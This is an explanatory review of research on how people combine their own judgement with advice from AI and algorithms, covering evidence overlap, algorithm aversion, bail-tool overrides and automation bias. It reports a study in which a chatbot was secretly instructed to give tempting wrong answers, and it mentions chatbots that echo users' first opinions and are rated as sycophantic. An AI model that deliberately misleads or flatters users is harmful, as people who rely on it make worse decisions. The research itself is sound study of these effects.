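Suppose each cue has a capability of 0.04, so someone with a single cue would be right 56% of the time. The radiologist has 50 cues, so her capability is 2 and her accuracy is 84.1%. A weak AI tool has 15 cues, so its capability is 0.6 and its accuracy is 70.8%. She has 12 of the tool's cues. The evidence overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has, here 12/15 = 0.8.

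On one X-ray, the 12 shared cues add up to +0.8, her other 38 cues to −1.3 and the tool's three new cues to +0.1. Her own total is −0.5, so she answers "normal". The tool's total is +0.9, so its output is "enlarged". If she adds the two totals as though they were independent, she gets +0.4 and changes her diagnosis. But that sum counts the shared cues' +0.8 twice. Counting every cue once gives −0.4, and she would have kept her answer.

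Counting the shared cues twice makes her decisions noisier on average, although the doubled cues sometimes point the right way. The combined total contains 41 cues once and 12 cues twice, so its average is 0.04 × (41 + 24) = 2.6. Doubling a cue quadruples its variance, so the total's variance is 2 × 0.04 × (41 + 48) = 7.12. The average is 2.6/√7.12 = 0.97 standard deviations above zero, compared with 1 for her own evidence. Her accuracy falls from 84.1% to 83.5%, even though the tool added three new cues.

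### Awareness and trust

The model has one parameter for how much of the overlap a person notices and another for how much she discounts whatever an AI tells her. Awareness, α, runs from 0 to 1, and she acts as if the overlap were αλ. Trust, β, multiplies the weight she would otherwise give the AI's evidence, so 1 means no discount and 0.5 halves the weight. Trust here means a form of reliance rather than an attitude.

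Let *h* be the person's capability and *a* the AI's. She multiplies her own total by a weight *u* and the AI's by a weight *v*, then adds them:

u = (h − αλa) / (h − α²λ²a)

v = β × h(1 − αλ) / (h − α²λ²a)

The pair's accuracy is Φ(r), where

r = (uh + va) / √(2(u²h + v²a + 2uvλa))

The numerator is the average of the combined total, and the denominator is its standard deviation. The last term under the root, 2uvλa, is the extra noise from shared cues. Someone who ignores overlap and applies no discount has α = 0 and β = 1, so both weights are 1. Someone who combines the two totals perfectly has α = 1 and β = 1, and with the weak tool would give her own total a weight of 0.94 and the tool's 0.25.

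Suppose the radiologist now has a strong tool with 200 cues, which give it a capability of 8. The tool shares 40 cues with her, so the overlap is only 0.2.

| | Weak tool | Strong tool |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Tool alone | 70.8% | 97.7% |
| Pair, ignoring overlap | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Pair, combining the two totals perfectly | 84.3% | 97.8% |
| Every distinct cue counted once | 84.8% | 98.0% |

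The pair with the strong tool does much better than the radiologist alone but slightly worse than the tool alone. Overlap measures only how much of the tool's evidence is redundant for her. The tool already has 40 of her 50 cues, so she adds only ten. She should give its total four times the weight of her own, but she weights them equally, which gives her own noise too much influence.

The last two rows of the table differ because a total doesn't show which cues went into it. Even a perfect reasoner who sees only "my total" and "the tool's total" can't remove the cues counted twice, and can only choose good weights for the two totals. To reach 84.8% with the weak tool, the radiologist would have to know which cues the tool used and leave out those she had already counted.

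### When the AI helps, hurts or should decide alone

For a person who ignores overlap and applies no discount, two comparisons settle which arrangement is most accurate. Let *x* be the AI's capability divided by the person's. Squaring the formulas and removing the common factors shows that the pair beats the person when

(1 + x)² > 1 + x + 2λx, which simplifies to x > 2λ − 1

and that it beats the AI when

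(1 + x)² > x(1 + x + 2λx), which simplifies to 1 + x > 2λx²

These conditions divide all combinations of capability and overlap into three regions. If only the first condition fails, the person does best alone, which Kong and colleagues call impairment. If only the second fails, the AI does best alone (automation). If both hold, the person and the AI do best together (complementarity). The weak tool impairs the radiologist because its *x* of 0.3 is below 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The strong tool should decide alone because its *x* is 4, and 1 + 4 is less than 2 × 0.2 × 16 = 6.4.

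For a person who is right 84.1% of the time, the model gives these boundaries in terms of the AI's own accuracy:

| Overlap | Person best alone | Pair best | AI best alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never | below 96.5% | above 96.5% |
| 0.5 | never | below 89.8% | above 89.8% |
| 0.8 | below 78.1% | 78.1% to 86.0% | above 86.0% |
| 1 | below 84.1% | never | above 84.1% |

If the person already has fewer than half of the AI's cues, even a weak AI helps, because it adds more new evidence than old. When the overlap is above one half, improving the AI can at first lower her accuracy. At an overlap of 0.8, her accuracy is lowest when the AI is right about 68% of the time, and it recovers to 84.1% only when the AI reaches 78%.

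But the losses are small. Even if the tool had no new cues, this radiologist would never fall below 82.7%, as long as she gave its total no more weight than her own. In this model, double-counting alone can't cause a drop of five or ten points. That would take another mistake, such as trusting a poor AI far too much.

In the model, an AI that is more capable than the person always helps her, as long as her trust in it is between 0 and 1. She may still do worse than the AI, but not worse than she would have done alone. An adviser that is often right can therefore make her less accurate only if it is right less often than she is, and mostly for reasons she already knows.

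### Why distrust can protect someone who double-counts

Distrust shrinks the second copy of the shared evidence. It also shrinks the new evidence, so some intermediate level works best. For someone who ignores overlap, that level is

best trust = h(1 − λ) / (h − λa)

With the weak tool, the best trust is 0.4/1.52 = 0.26. A radiologist who discounts the tool that heavily reaches 84.3%, the same as with perfect weighting, even if she knows nothing about the overlap. The best trust is below 1 whenever the AI is less capable than the person and shares some of her evidence.

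When the AI is more capable, the formula gives a value above 1, and for the strong tool it gives 4. If the practice replaces the weak tool with the strong one and the radiologist keeps her trust at 0.26, she will be right 94.2% of the time, which is 3.2 points below the 97.4% she would reach at full trust. The same trust had gained her 0.8 points with the weak tool.

Changing the AI avoids this problem, because lower overlap always helps someone who ignores the overlap. A tool with a capability of 2 and an overlap of 0.8 is as accurate as the radiologist and raises her accuracy to 85.4%. A tool with half that capability and an overlap of 0.2 is right only 76% of the time, yet it raises her accuracy to 87.5%. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* likewise concludes, from research by its economist Alex Moehring, that a slightly weaker AI can improve the team more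 if its training relies on information independent of what the person sees.

Making the AI bigger may not reduce the overlap. If an AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap equals the share of the pool that the person already has, whether the AI has ten cues or a thousand. This would not hold for an AI that gains access to a new kind of data, such as blood tests alongside images, or for a chatbot that shifts its answer towards the user's first opinion, since that opinion then becomes part of its evidence.

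### What the information is worth and what misuse costs

The same six researchers had published a more general result nine months earlier. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of assistance into two parts:

gain over the person alone = value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it

The value is how much a perfect reasoner with the person's knowledge would improve by using the AI. It can't be negative, because such a reasoner could ignore a useless signal. The penalty measures how far the person's actual decisions are from the perfect reasoner's. The equation holds exactly for several common ways of scoring errors, including squared error. It doesn't depend on correlation neglect, because the penalty can include any kind of misuse.

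Suppose a person is estimating a number, and her evidence is as precise as her background knowledge. An AI with a fifth of that precision, and an overlap of 0.8, gives her its own estimate. Her expected squared error alone is 0.500. Using the AI's estimate perfectly would reduce it to 0.498, an improvement of only 0.002. If she ignores the overlap, her error rises to 0.521, which is 0.023 higher than with perfect use.

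An AI can also be more useful to a person than it is alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Considered by itself, a flag from either one means the patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill, too low for a risky treatment. If their evidence is independent, flags from both raise the chance to 83.1%, which can be enough to change the treatment. A doctor who wrongly assumed independence would treat people based on one piece of evidence counted twice.

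For numerical estimates, Amin and colleagues find the same cutoff of one half, above which a weak AI does harm. But complementarity disappears sooner, at an overlap of 0.75 with the precisions in the example above, whereas in the yes-or-no model it lasts until the overlap is complete. The exact boundaries depend on how errors are counted. Double-counting makes an estimate too extreme, which adds to the squared error even when the estimate errs in no particular direction, but excess confidence in the right answer doesn't make a yes-or-no decision any worse.

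### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better adviser

The best field evidence for correlation neglect comes from medicine. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023 and since revised), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. There were four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities for various diseases, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to patients' histories.

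Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the combined opinion of five specialists. They ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, each radiologist worked through the four conditions with different patients. In the second, each radiologist read the same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. In the third, the radiologists always read a case without the AI before reading it with the AI. The researchers found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality.

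The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance, even though they moved their probability estimates towards the AI's. Diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. They also improved when the radiologist was unsure and got worse when the radiologist was confident. Clinical histories did help, which shows that radiologists can use additional information and that they have some the AI lacks.

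Agarwal and colleagues then used the readings with and without AI to estimate how each radiologist had combined the evidence. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The researchers show that underweighting alone could never make assistance harmful, since giving good information too little weight is still better than ignoring it, but treating the prediction as independent can. They calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. Many more would go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

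This supports the general account but fits the model of Kong and colleagues less well. In that model, an AI that is more capable than the person always improves her accuracy, even if she distrusts it and ignores overlap. The AI was more capable than most of these radiologists, yet it didn't improve accuracy on average. The model could still be consistent with this result if the gains were too small for the experiment to detect, or if losses among the best radiologists cancelled the others' gains. The model also assumes that both answers are equally likely, which is rarely true of a disease. Kong and colleagues prove that when one answer is more common, the pair is less accurate than one of its members under a wider range of conditions.

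### Fitting the model to ChatBench

Kong and colleagues fitted their own model to ChatBench, a study in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, stated their confidence, and then answered again with help from one of two 2024 language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues used only the cases where the AI recommended a definite answer, which left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

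Workers' accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so this group falls in the automation region, where the AI does better on its own. Workers with Llama reached 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, which is too close to tell apart. Workers behaved almost identically with the two AIs once the researchers accounted for whether the worker and the AI were right, so the difference between the groups came mainly from GPT-4o being more accurate.

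The estimate of trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of its ideal weight. A second method gave 0.254. To see what more trust would achieve, the researchers simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. For Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Unlike the rule, workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

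The figure of 0.285 probably overstates how much the workers distrusted the AI. The model measures the strength of the AI's evidence on a question by the AI's accuracy over about 50 attempts at it. For 62% of the answers, the AI had been right every time or wrong every time, which the researchers entered as 99.5% or 0.5%. A worker saw one conversation and had no such record. Someone who knew only that these AIs were right about 84% of the time would reasonably give their answers about a third of the weight appropriate for 99.5% accuracy. Much of the apparent distrust could therefore be due to missing information. Workers still relied on GPT-4o too little, since they would have scored three points more by accepting all its answers.

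Awareness of overlap was harder to estimate. In principle, it can be estimated by comparing two AIs with different overlaps, because a person who notices overlap gives less weight to the more redundant AI, while a person who doesn't gives both the same weight. In ChatBench the overlaps were too small for this to work well. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of overlap are 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with about 0.20 in mathematics and almost none in moral reasoning. One method gave an awareness estimate of 0.315 and another gave 1, the highest possible value. The two methods also differ on which AI overlapped more with the workers.

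The researchers describe workers' awareness of the overlap as only weakly identified, but they reject complete neglect. That rejection is also shaky, because one of their three tests shows only that some overlap existed, not whether workers noticed it, and another barely reaches significance (p = 0.048). ChatBench is good evidence that people used a strong AI too little, but poor evidence about double-counting, because there was little shared evidence to count twice.

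### Do people combine evidence this way?

The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation when a judgement sums up many small cues. It is much less suitable when one clue is decisive, such as a visible fracture. In ChatBench, the formula for accuracy alone gives 84% for GPT-4o and 82% for Llama, against true scores of 88% and 79%. Kong and colleagues therefore used measured accuracies throughout. Errors of three or four points are larger than most of the gaps between the three regions. The model helps explain why a given change would help or hurt, but an organisation deciding whether its own system should advise or act alone would have to measure the person, the AI and the pair rather than rely on the formula.

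*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) poses a stronger challenge to the assumption that people add log-likelihood ratios with fixed weights. In the study, 377 people in the United States each saw 160 photographs of faces. For each one, they moved a slider to give the chance that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs, before and after the verdict. Participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. In 78.6% of cases, participants didn't change their belief.

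The AI gave the verdict "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't. If the verdict is independent of what the participant saw, it should multiply the odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75. The table compares that rule, at full weight and at the weight from ChatBench, with what participants did on average after this verdict.

| Belief before the verdict | Full weight | Weight of 0.285 | Observed |
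|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 3% | 32% |
| about 45% | 69% | 52% | about 53% |
| 70% | 87% | 76% | about 70% |

The lower weight works well for people who were nearly undecided, but not for people who were almost certain that the face was under 21. They moved by 29 points on average, where the rule predicts less than one. No fixed weight fits both groups, because any weight large enough for the confident people would move the undecided ones far too much. As with weight on advice, these averages may mix people who don't move with people who change their minds completely. Extreme positions on a slider may also overstate how sure people were, but Kovach and colleagues report that the fixed-weight rule still fitted worse than two alternatives when they allowed for that. In one of the alternatives, people ignore a verdict they already lean towards and otherwise move part of the way to 50%.

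The last row of the table is also evidence against the echo chamber, which should have made people who already leaned towards the AI's answer more certain. On average, they didn't become more certain. Perhaps correlation neglect depends on the form of the advice. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists probabilities, which people may be more inclined to combine numerically. In the first version of that paper, a model with fixed weights and neglect of shared evidence outperformed 11 others. When the AI gives only a verdict, people have no probability to combine with their own. Kovach and colleagues told half their participants how accurate the AI was, but this made almost no difference to how they revised their beliefs.

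People also differ in how much weight they give to advice. In the face experiment, 32 of the 377 participants never changed a belief. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants gave an AI's output nearly as much weight as their own estimates, though more experienced participants gave it less. If experienced people already have more of the evidence the AI uses, they may be right to give its output less weight, provided that the AI isn't better than they are.

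People who revise their judgement most when an AI contradicts a firm belief may make worse judgements even if they don't count shared evidence twice, because they give way when their own evidence is strongest. The radiologists got worse in just those cases, when they had been confident. Neglecting shared evidence can produce the same pattern, as it does in Agarwal and colleagues' model. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varies how much evidence the person and the AI share while keeping the accuracy of both the same.

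## Why people reject advice that would have helped

The ChatBench workers would have scored higher if they had accepted everything GPT-4o recommended. One possible explanation is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm's is better. Rejecting good advice isn't enough to show aversion, because people often give human advice too little weight as well. A test for aversion has to compare how people treat human and algorithmic advice, either by letting them choose between a human and an algorithm or by labelling the same advice as coming from one or the other.

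### After the algorithm makes a mistake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from the title of a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Their participants played business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to predict the student's later success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model predicted the same outcome from the same facts.

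The first study had 361 participants in four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they had done, one saw the model's results, one did both, and one skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants would determine their bonus.

People who had seen both sets of results were far less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points. The model was still the better choice, since its forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38. Afterwards, participants rated their confidence in each on a scale from 1 to 5:

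| Results seen in practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Some loss of confidence in this model was reasonable, because it was off by 22 percentiles on average, and someone who answered "50th percentile" for every student would be off by about 25. But the participants were off by 27, and seeing their own errors barely changed their confidence in themselves. Even among people equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

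The pattern also appeared when the model was much better. In a study where 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, the model made about half as much error as the participants. People who had seen both perform were again less likely to choose the model, but the gap was only about 15 points. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both perform saw the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at those people, the effect remained in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison and was too weak to be statistically significant in the fourth.

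Pride in one's own forecasts probably contributes to the effect but can't fully explain it, because the effect persisted when people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant. People seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. In another study, some participants earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual five. Compared with the other participants, they were more confident in their own forecasts but no more confident in the model's, and they chose the model less often.

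### Letting people adjust the forecast

People were much more likely to choose an imperfect model when they could slightly adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants learned that a model was imperfect and then chose between its forecasts of students' test scores and their own. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

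The amount of control people had hardly mattered. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could, whether the limit on changes was two, five or ten percentiles. People seem to have wanted only some say in the forecast.

An organisation risks little by letting employees adjust a model's forecasts within a tight limit. If an employee can move a forecast by at most two percentiles, a bad adjustment can add at most two percentiles of error, while refusing to use the model at all could add much more. But the limit also prevents someone who knows that a forecast is badly wrong from correcting it. That didn't matter much here, because the participants had no information about the students that the model lacked.

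### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite pattern. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other people. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Forecasts of songs' popularity and of romantic attraction gave similar results.

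The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who hadn't seen the model's results were also more confident in it than in themselves. The choices differed too. Someone who gives advice a weight of 0.45 keeps more than half of their own opinion, while someone who bets on a model gives theirs up entirely. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another person's.

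People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. The advice of 163 pounds was an average of hundreds of earlier guesses and was almost exactly right, so participants should have moved their own estimates nearly all the way to it. They moved them less than halfway, even when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. In another experiment, national security professionals who made forecasts for a living used an algorithm's advice less than ordinary participants did, which hurt their accuracy.

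### What the larger syntheses find

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. If either condition fails, they favour the human. They tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Responses to AI were 0.27 standard deviations more favourable than responses to humans where both conditions held, and 0.50 standard deviations less favourable elsewhere.

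This fits the earlier experiments. People may expect an algorithm to be good at guessing a weight from a photograph, and they may see little need for a personal touch in the task. Watching the algorithm miss lowers their opinion of its ability, so the first condition is no longer met. The second condition helps explain a finding that Logg and colleagues cite, in which people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a recommendation for an operation from a doctor than from a computer.

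In the capability half of the account, people prefer the adviser they think is better, which is not very surprising. It is harder to explain why they misjudge which adviser is better. The account also doesn't establish whether people are wrong to want individual treatment. A patient with an unusual history may be right to doubt a prediction made without it.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates aversion based on beliefs about an algorithm's ability from a plain dislike of using one. Evidence of accuracy could correct a mistaken belief but might not reduce dislike. When participants in an online experiment rated answers to economic questions, they didn't systematically favour those from humans. But rating an answer is less of a commitment than handing over a decision, so people could still dislike relying on an algorithm.

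Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people. The average effect was −0.21 standard deviations, a mild aversion. With an effect of that size, if one person rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the lower rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no aversion. Responses varied with the kind of AI and its use, and changed over time.

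Zehnle and colleagues attribute part of the aversion to how researchers study it. Only 67 of the 440 effects were based on behaviour, so most of the evidence concerns what people thought or said they would do. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies. Qin and colleagues' synthesis offers some support, since people responded more favourably to AI when different groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. Seeing the two together may encourage people to express a preference that would not otherwise affect their decision.

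Questionnaires can overstate either people's objections to AI or their appreciation of it. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, so people can speak well of an AI and then use it less than their praise would suggest.

### Stated preference and actual influence

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, measured both which advisers people preferred and how much advice changed the same people's decisions. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a news report on the research, describes three experiments with more than 1,250 participants. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most preferred a human. They then decided how much real money to invest, received advice from a randomly chosen adviser and could change the amount. Human and AI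 advice influenced their decisions about equally.

In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI's advice. The researchers suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how useful a particular recommendation seems.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an earlier account of the work, describes two experiments, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and one with 578 people over 26 rounds. In the first, the average preference was 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). That is close to indifference, so it isn't surprising that preference had little effect on the average person. People with strong preferences gave more weight to advice from the kind of adviser they preferred. The average weight on advice was 0.43,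 but the researchers didn't test how good the advice was, so we don't know whether that was too little or too much.

Randomly assigning advisers also removes the choice of whom to ask, where a preference is likely to have the most effect. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three paid experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional and were more satisfied with them. Yet when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. They seem to have been unsure what ChatGPT could do until they saw its recommendations.

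Someone who would follow good AI advice may therefore never ask for it. An interface that shows a sample recommendation before people choose an adviser might help, and would be easy to test. It might not help to show how earlier recommendations turned out, because participants in the same experiments became less favourable towards ChatGPT when they saw investment results along the way. They appear to have judged the advice partly by those results, even though a sensible investment can lose money in any given month. The business-school participants may have made a similar mistake, since even the best available forecast of a student's success will often be wrong.

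Studies of customers show a similar gap between attitude and behaviour. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) combined 943 effect sizes from 327 studies and found that customers could be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but eventually chose or bought from them much as they did from people. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found that a chatbot influenced people's choice of investment fund more than human advisers did.

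People who think well of an AI adviser aren't necessarily influenced by it either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree). Donations were about the same in all three groups. People may have already known how much they wanted to give, leaving an adviser little to add.

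### When overriding the algorithm is right

In the forecasting experiments, the model used the same facts as the participants, so a person who rejected its forecast usually had no good reason to. People at work often have information that their software doesn't, so they can be right to reject its recommendation even if the software is more accurate on average.

Suppose a risk tool estimates from court records that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing the trial. The judge wants to detain only people whose chance is above 20%, so the tool recommends detention. The judge then notices that the defendant's sister has come to court and offers to bring him to the trial. Suppose relatives make such offers for 60% of the defendants who later appear but for only 30% of those who don't. The offer is half as common among people who miss their trials, so it halves the odds:

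new odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.30 / 0.60) = 0.21

Odds of 0.21 are a probability of about 18%, which is below the judge's limit, so releasing the defendant is right. If the tool had put the risk at 60%, the same offer would have lowered the risk only to 43%, and the judge should have followed the recommendation. The further the tool's estimate is from the limit, the stronger the extra information has to be to justify overriding the recommendation.

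The information must also be new to the tool. If the tool already accounts for family support, a judge who adjusts for it counts some of the same evidence twice. Private information can also mislead people because a vivid detail may seem more predictive than it is. A violent description in a police report might lead a judge to detain someone even if such descriptions are no more common among people who miss their trials than among people who attend them.

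### Testing overrides when the outcome is missing

Researchers can't easily check whether judges' overrides are right because they can observe the outcomes of only one kind. If a judge releases someone against the tool's recommendation, researchers can see whether that person returns to court. If the judge detains someone whom the tool recommended for release, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. An evaluation that counts only people who were released would therefore miss every mistaken detention.

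Differences between judges offer a way round this, provided that chance largely determines which judge gets which case. Imagine many defendants with the same risk score, all of whom the tool recommends for release. Strict judges release 70% of them, moderate judges 80% and lenient judges 90%. Out of every 100 such defendants, the numbers who go free and then miss their trials are:

| Judges | Released | Released and missed trial |
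|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 6 |
| Moderate | 80 | 9 |
| Lenient | 90 | 12 |

Each additional ten releases add three missed trials. If the pattern continues, releasing all 100 defendants would lead to 15 missed trials. Because the groups are alike, about 15 of the moderate judges' defendants would also have missed their trials if all had been released. Nine of them were released and did miss their trials, which leaves six among the 20 whom the judges detained, a risk of 30%.

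Detaining 20 of these defendants by lottery would have produced a group with a 15% risk. The tool can't do better than a lottery because it gives them all the same score. The moderate judges must have used information the tool lacked. If the defendants they detained had also had a 15% risk, their overrides would have been no better than random, and the tool's recommendation to release everyone in this group would have been the better policy. The calculation depends on the pattern continuing beyond the most lenient judges, which is a safer assumption when some of those judges release nearly everyone.

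*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used differences between judges to evaluate real bail decisions. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and appeared to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events.

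Most of the judges would have made more accurate decisions with fewer overrides. But a ban on overrides would also have removed the gains from the best judges, so it would make more sense to find out who overrides well. However, the study measured accuracy by misconduct before trial. A judge who releases a single parent despite a high risk may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that detention would do more harm.

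*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) handles missing outcomes differently. It studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool scores each report's risk using administrative records. For some time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so the screeners saw scores that were too high or too low.

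The researchers could identify wrong scores by recalculating them, without knowing what happened to each child. Screeners changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is good evidence that the screeners could recognise some errors, perhaps because they had the caller's account and could check family records themselves. It doesn't show that they were right to override correctly calculated scores. A miscalculated score may conflict with obvious facts in the file, but a correctly calculated one is wrong only when something outside the tool's data matters. The bail judges had to recognise those cases, which is harder, and most of them failed.

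## Why people accept advice that is wrong

Most of the bail judges overrode their tool too often. People also make the opposite mistake and follow a machine when the evidence in front of them shows it is wrong. Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

### Errors of omission and commission

Some of the early evidence comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them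 that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

The aid failed 12 times. It did not announce six events, and a student who missed one of them made an error of omission. It also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and a student who followed one of them made an error of commission. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid followed 65% of the wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

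Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The 1999 abstract's statement that people without the aid did better holds only for the events on which the aid failed.

Too much trust in the aid doesn't explain the errors, because students underestimated how reliable it was. They estimated afterwards that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. If they thought during the task that nearly one recommendation in five was wrong, they had good reason to check the gauges, although each check took attention away from the joystick.

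Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulation in which almost all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But trying to make pilots feel accountable didn't significantly change their performance, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared, which makes their own accounts of what they checked unreliable.

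### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

A cockpit aid issues a short instruction, but a chatbot can also supply the reasoning, so a person who follows it may skip both the thinking and the checking. Shaw and Nave studied this in three experiments with 1,372 people (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026). Participants answered seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

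Most participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the problems. After opening it, they gave its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

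People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% right when it was faulty, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (15 in the paper's abstract).

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the tempting answer without help. The 14-point loss is a better measure. If all of it came from the 53% of problems on which people opened the chatbot, then faulty advice caused a net loss of about 27 right answers per 100 consultations.

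People with access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time got 51% right, averaged over correct and faulty advice, five points more than people working alone. Their confidence was 12 points higher, at 77 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who received a larger share of faulty answers.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem and the others unlimited time. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice reached 71.3% accuracy when its advice was correct and 12.1% when it was faulty. Time pressure didn't reliably change how well people distinguished correct advice from faulty advice.

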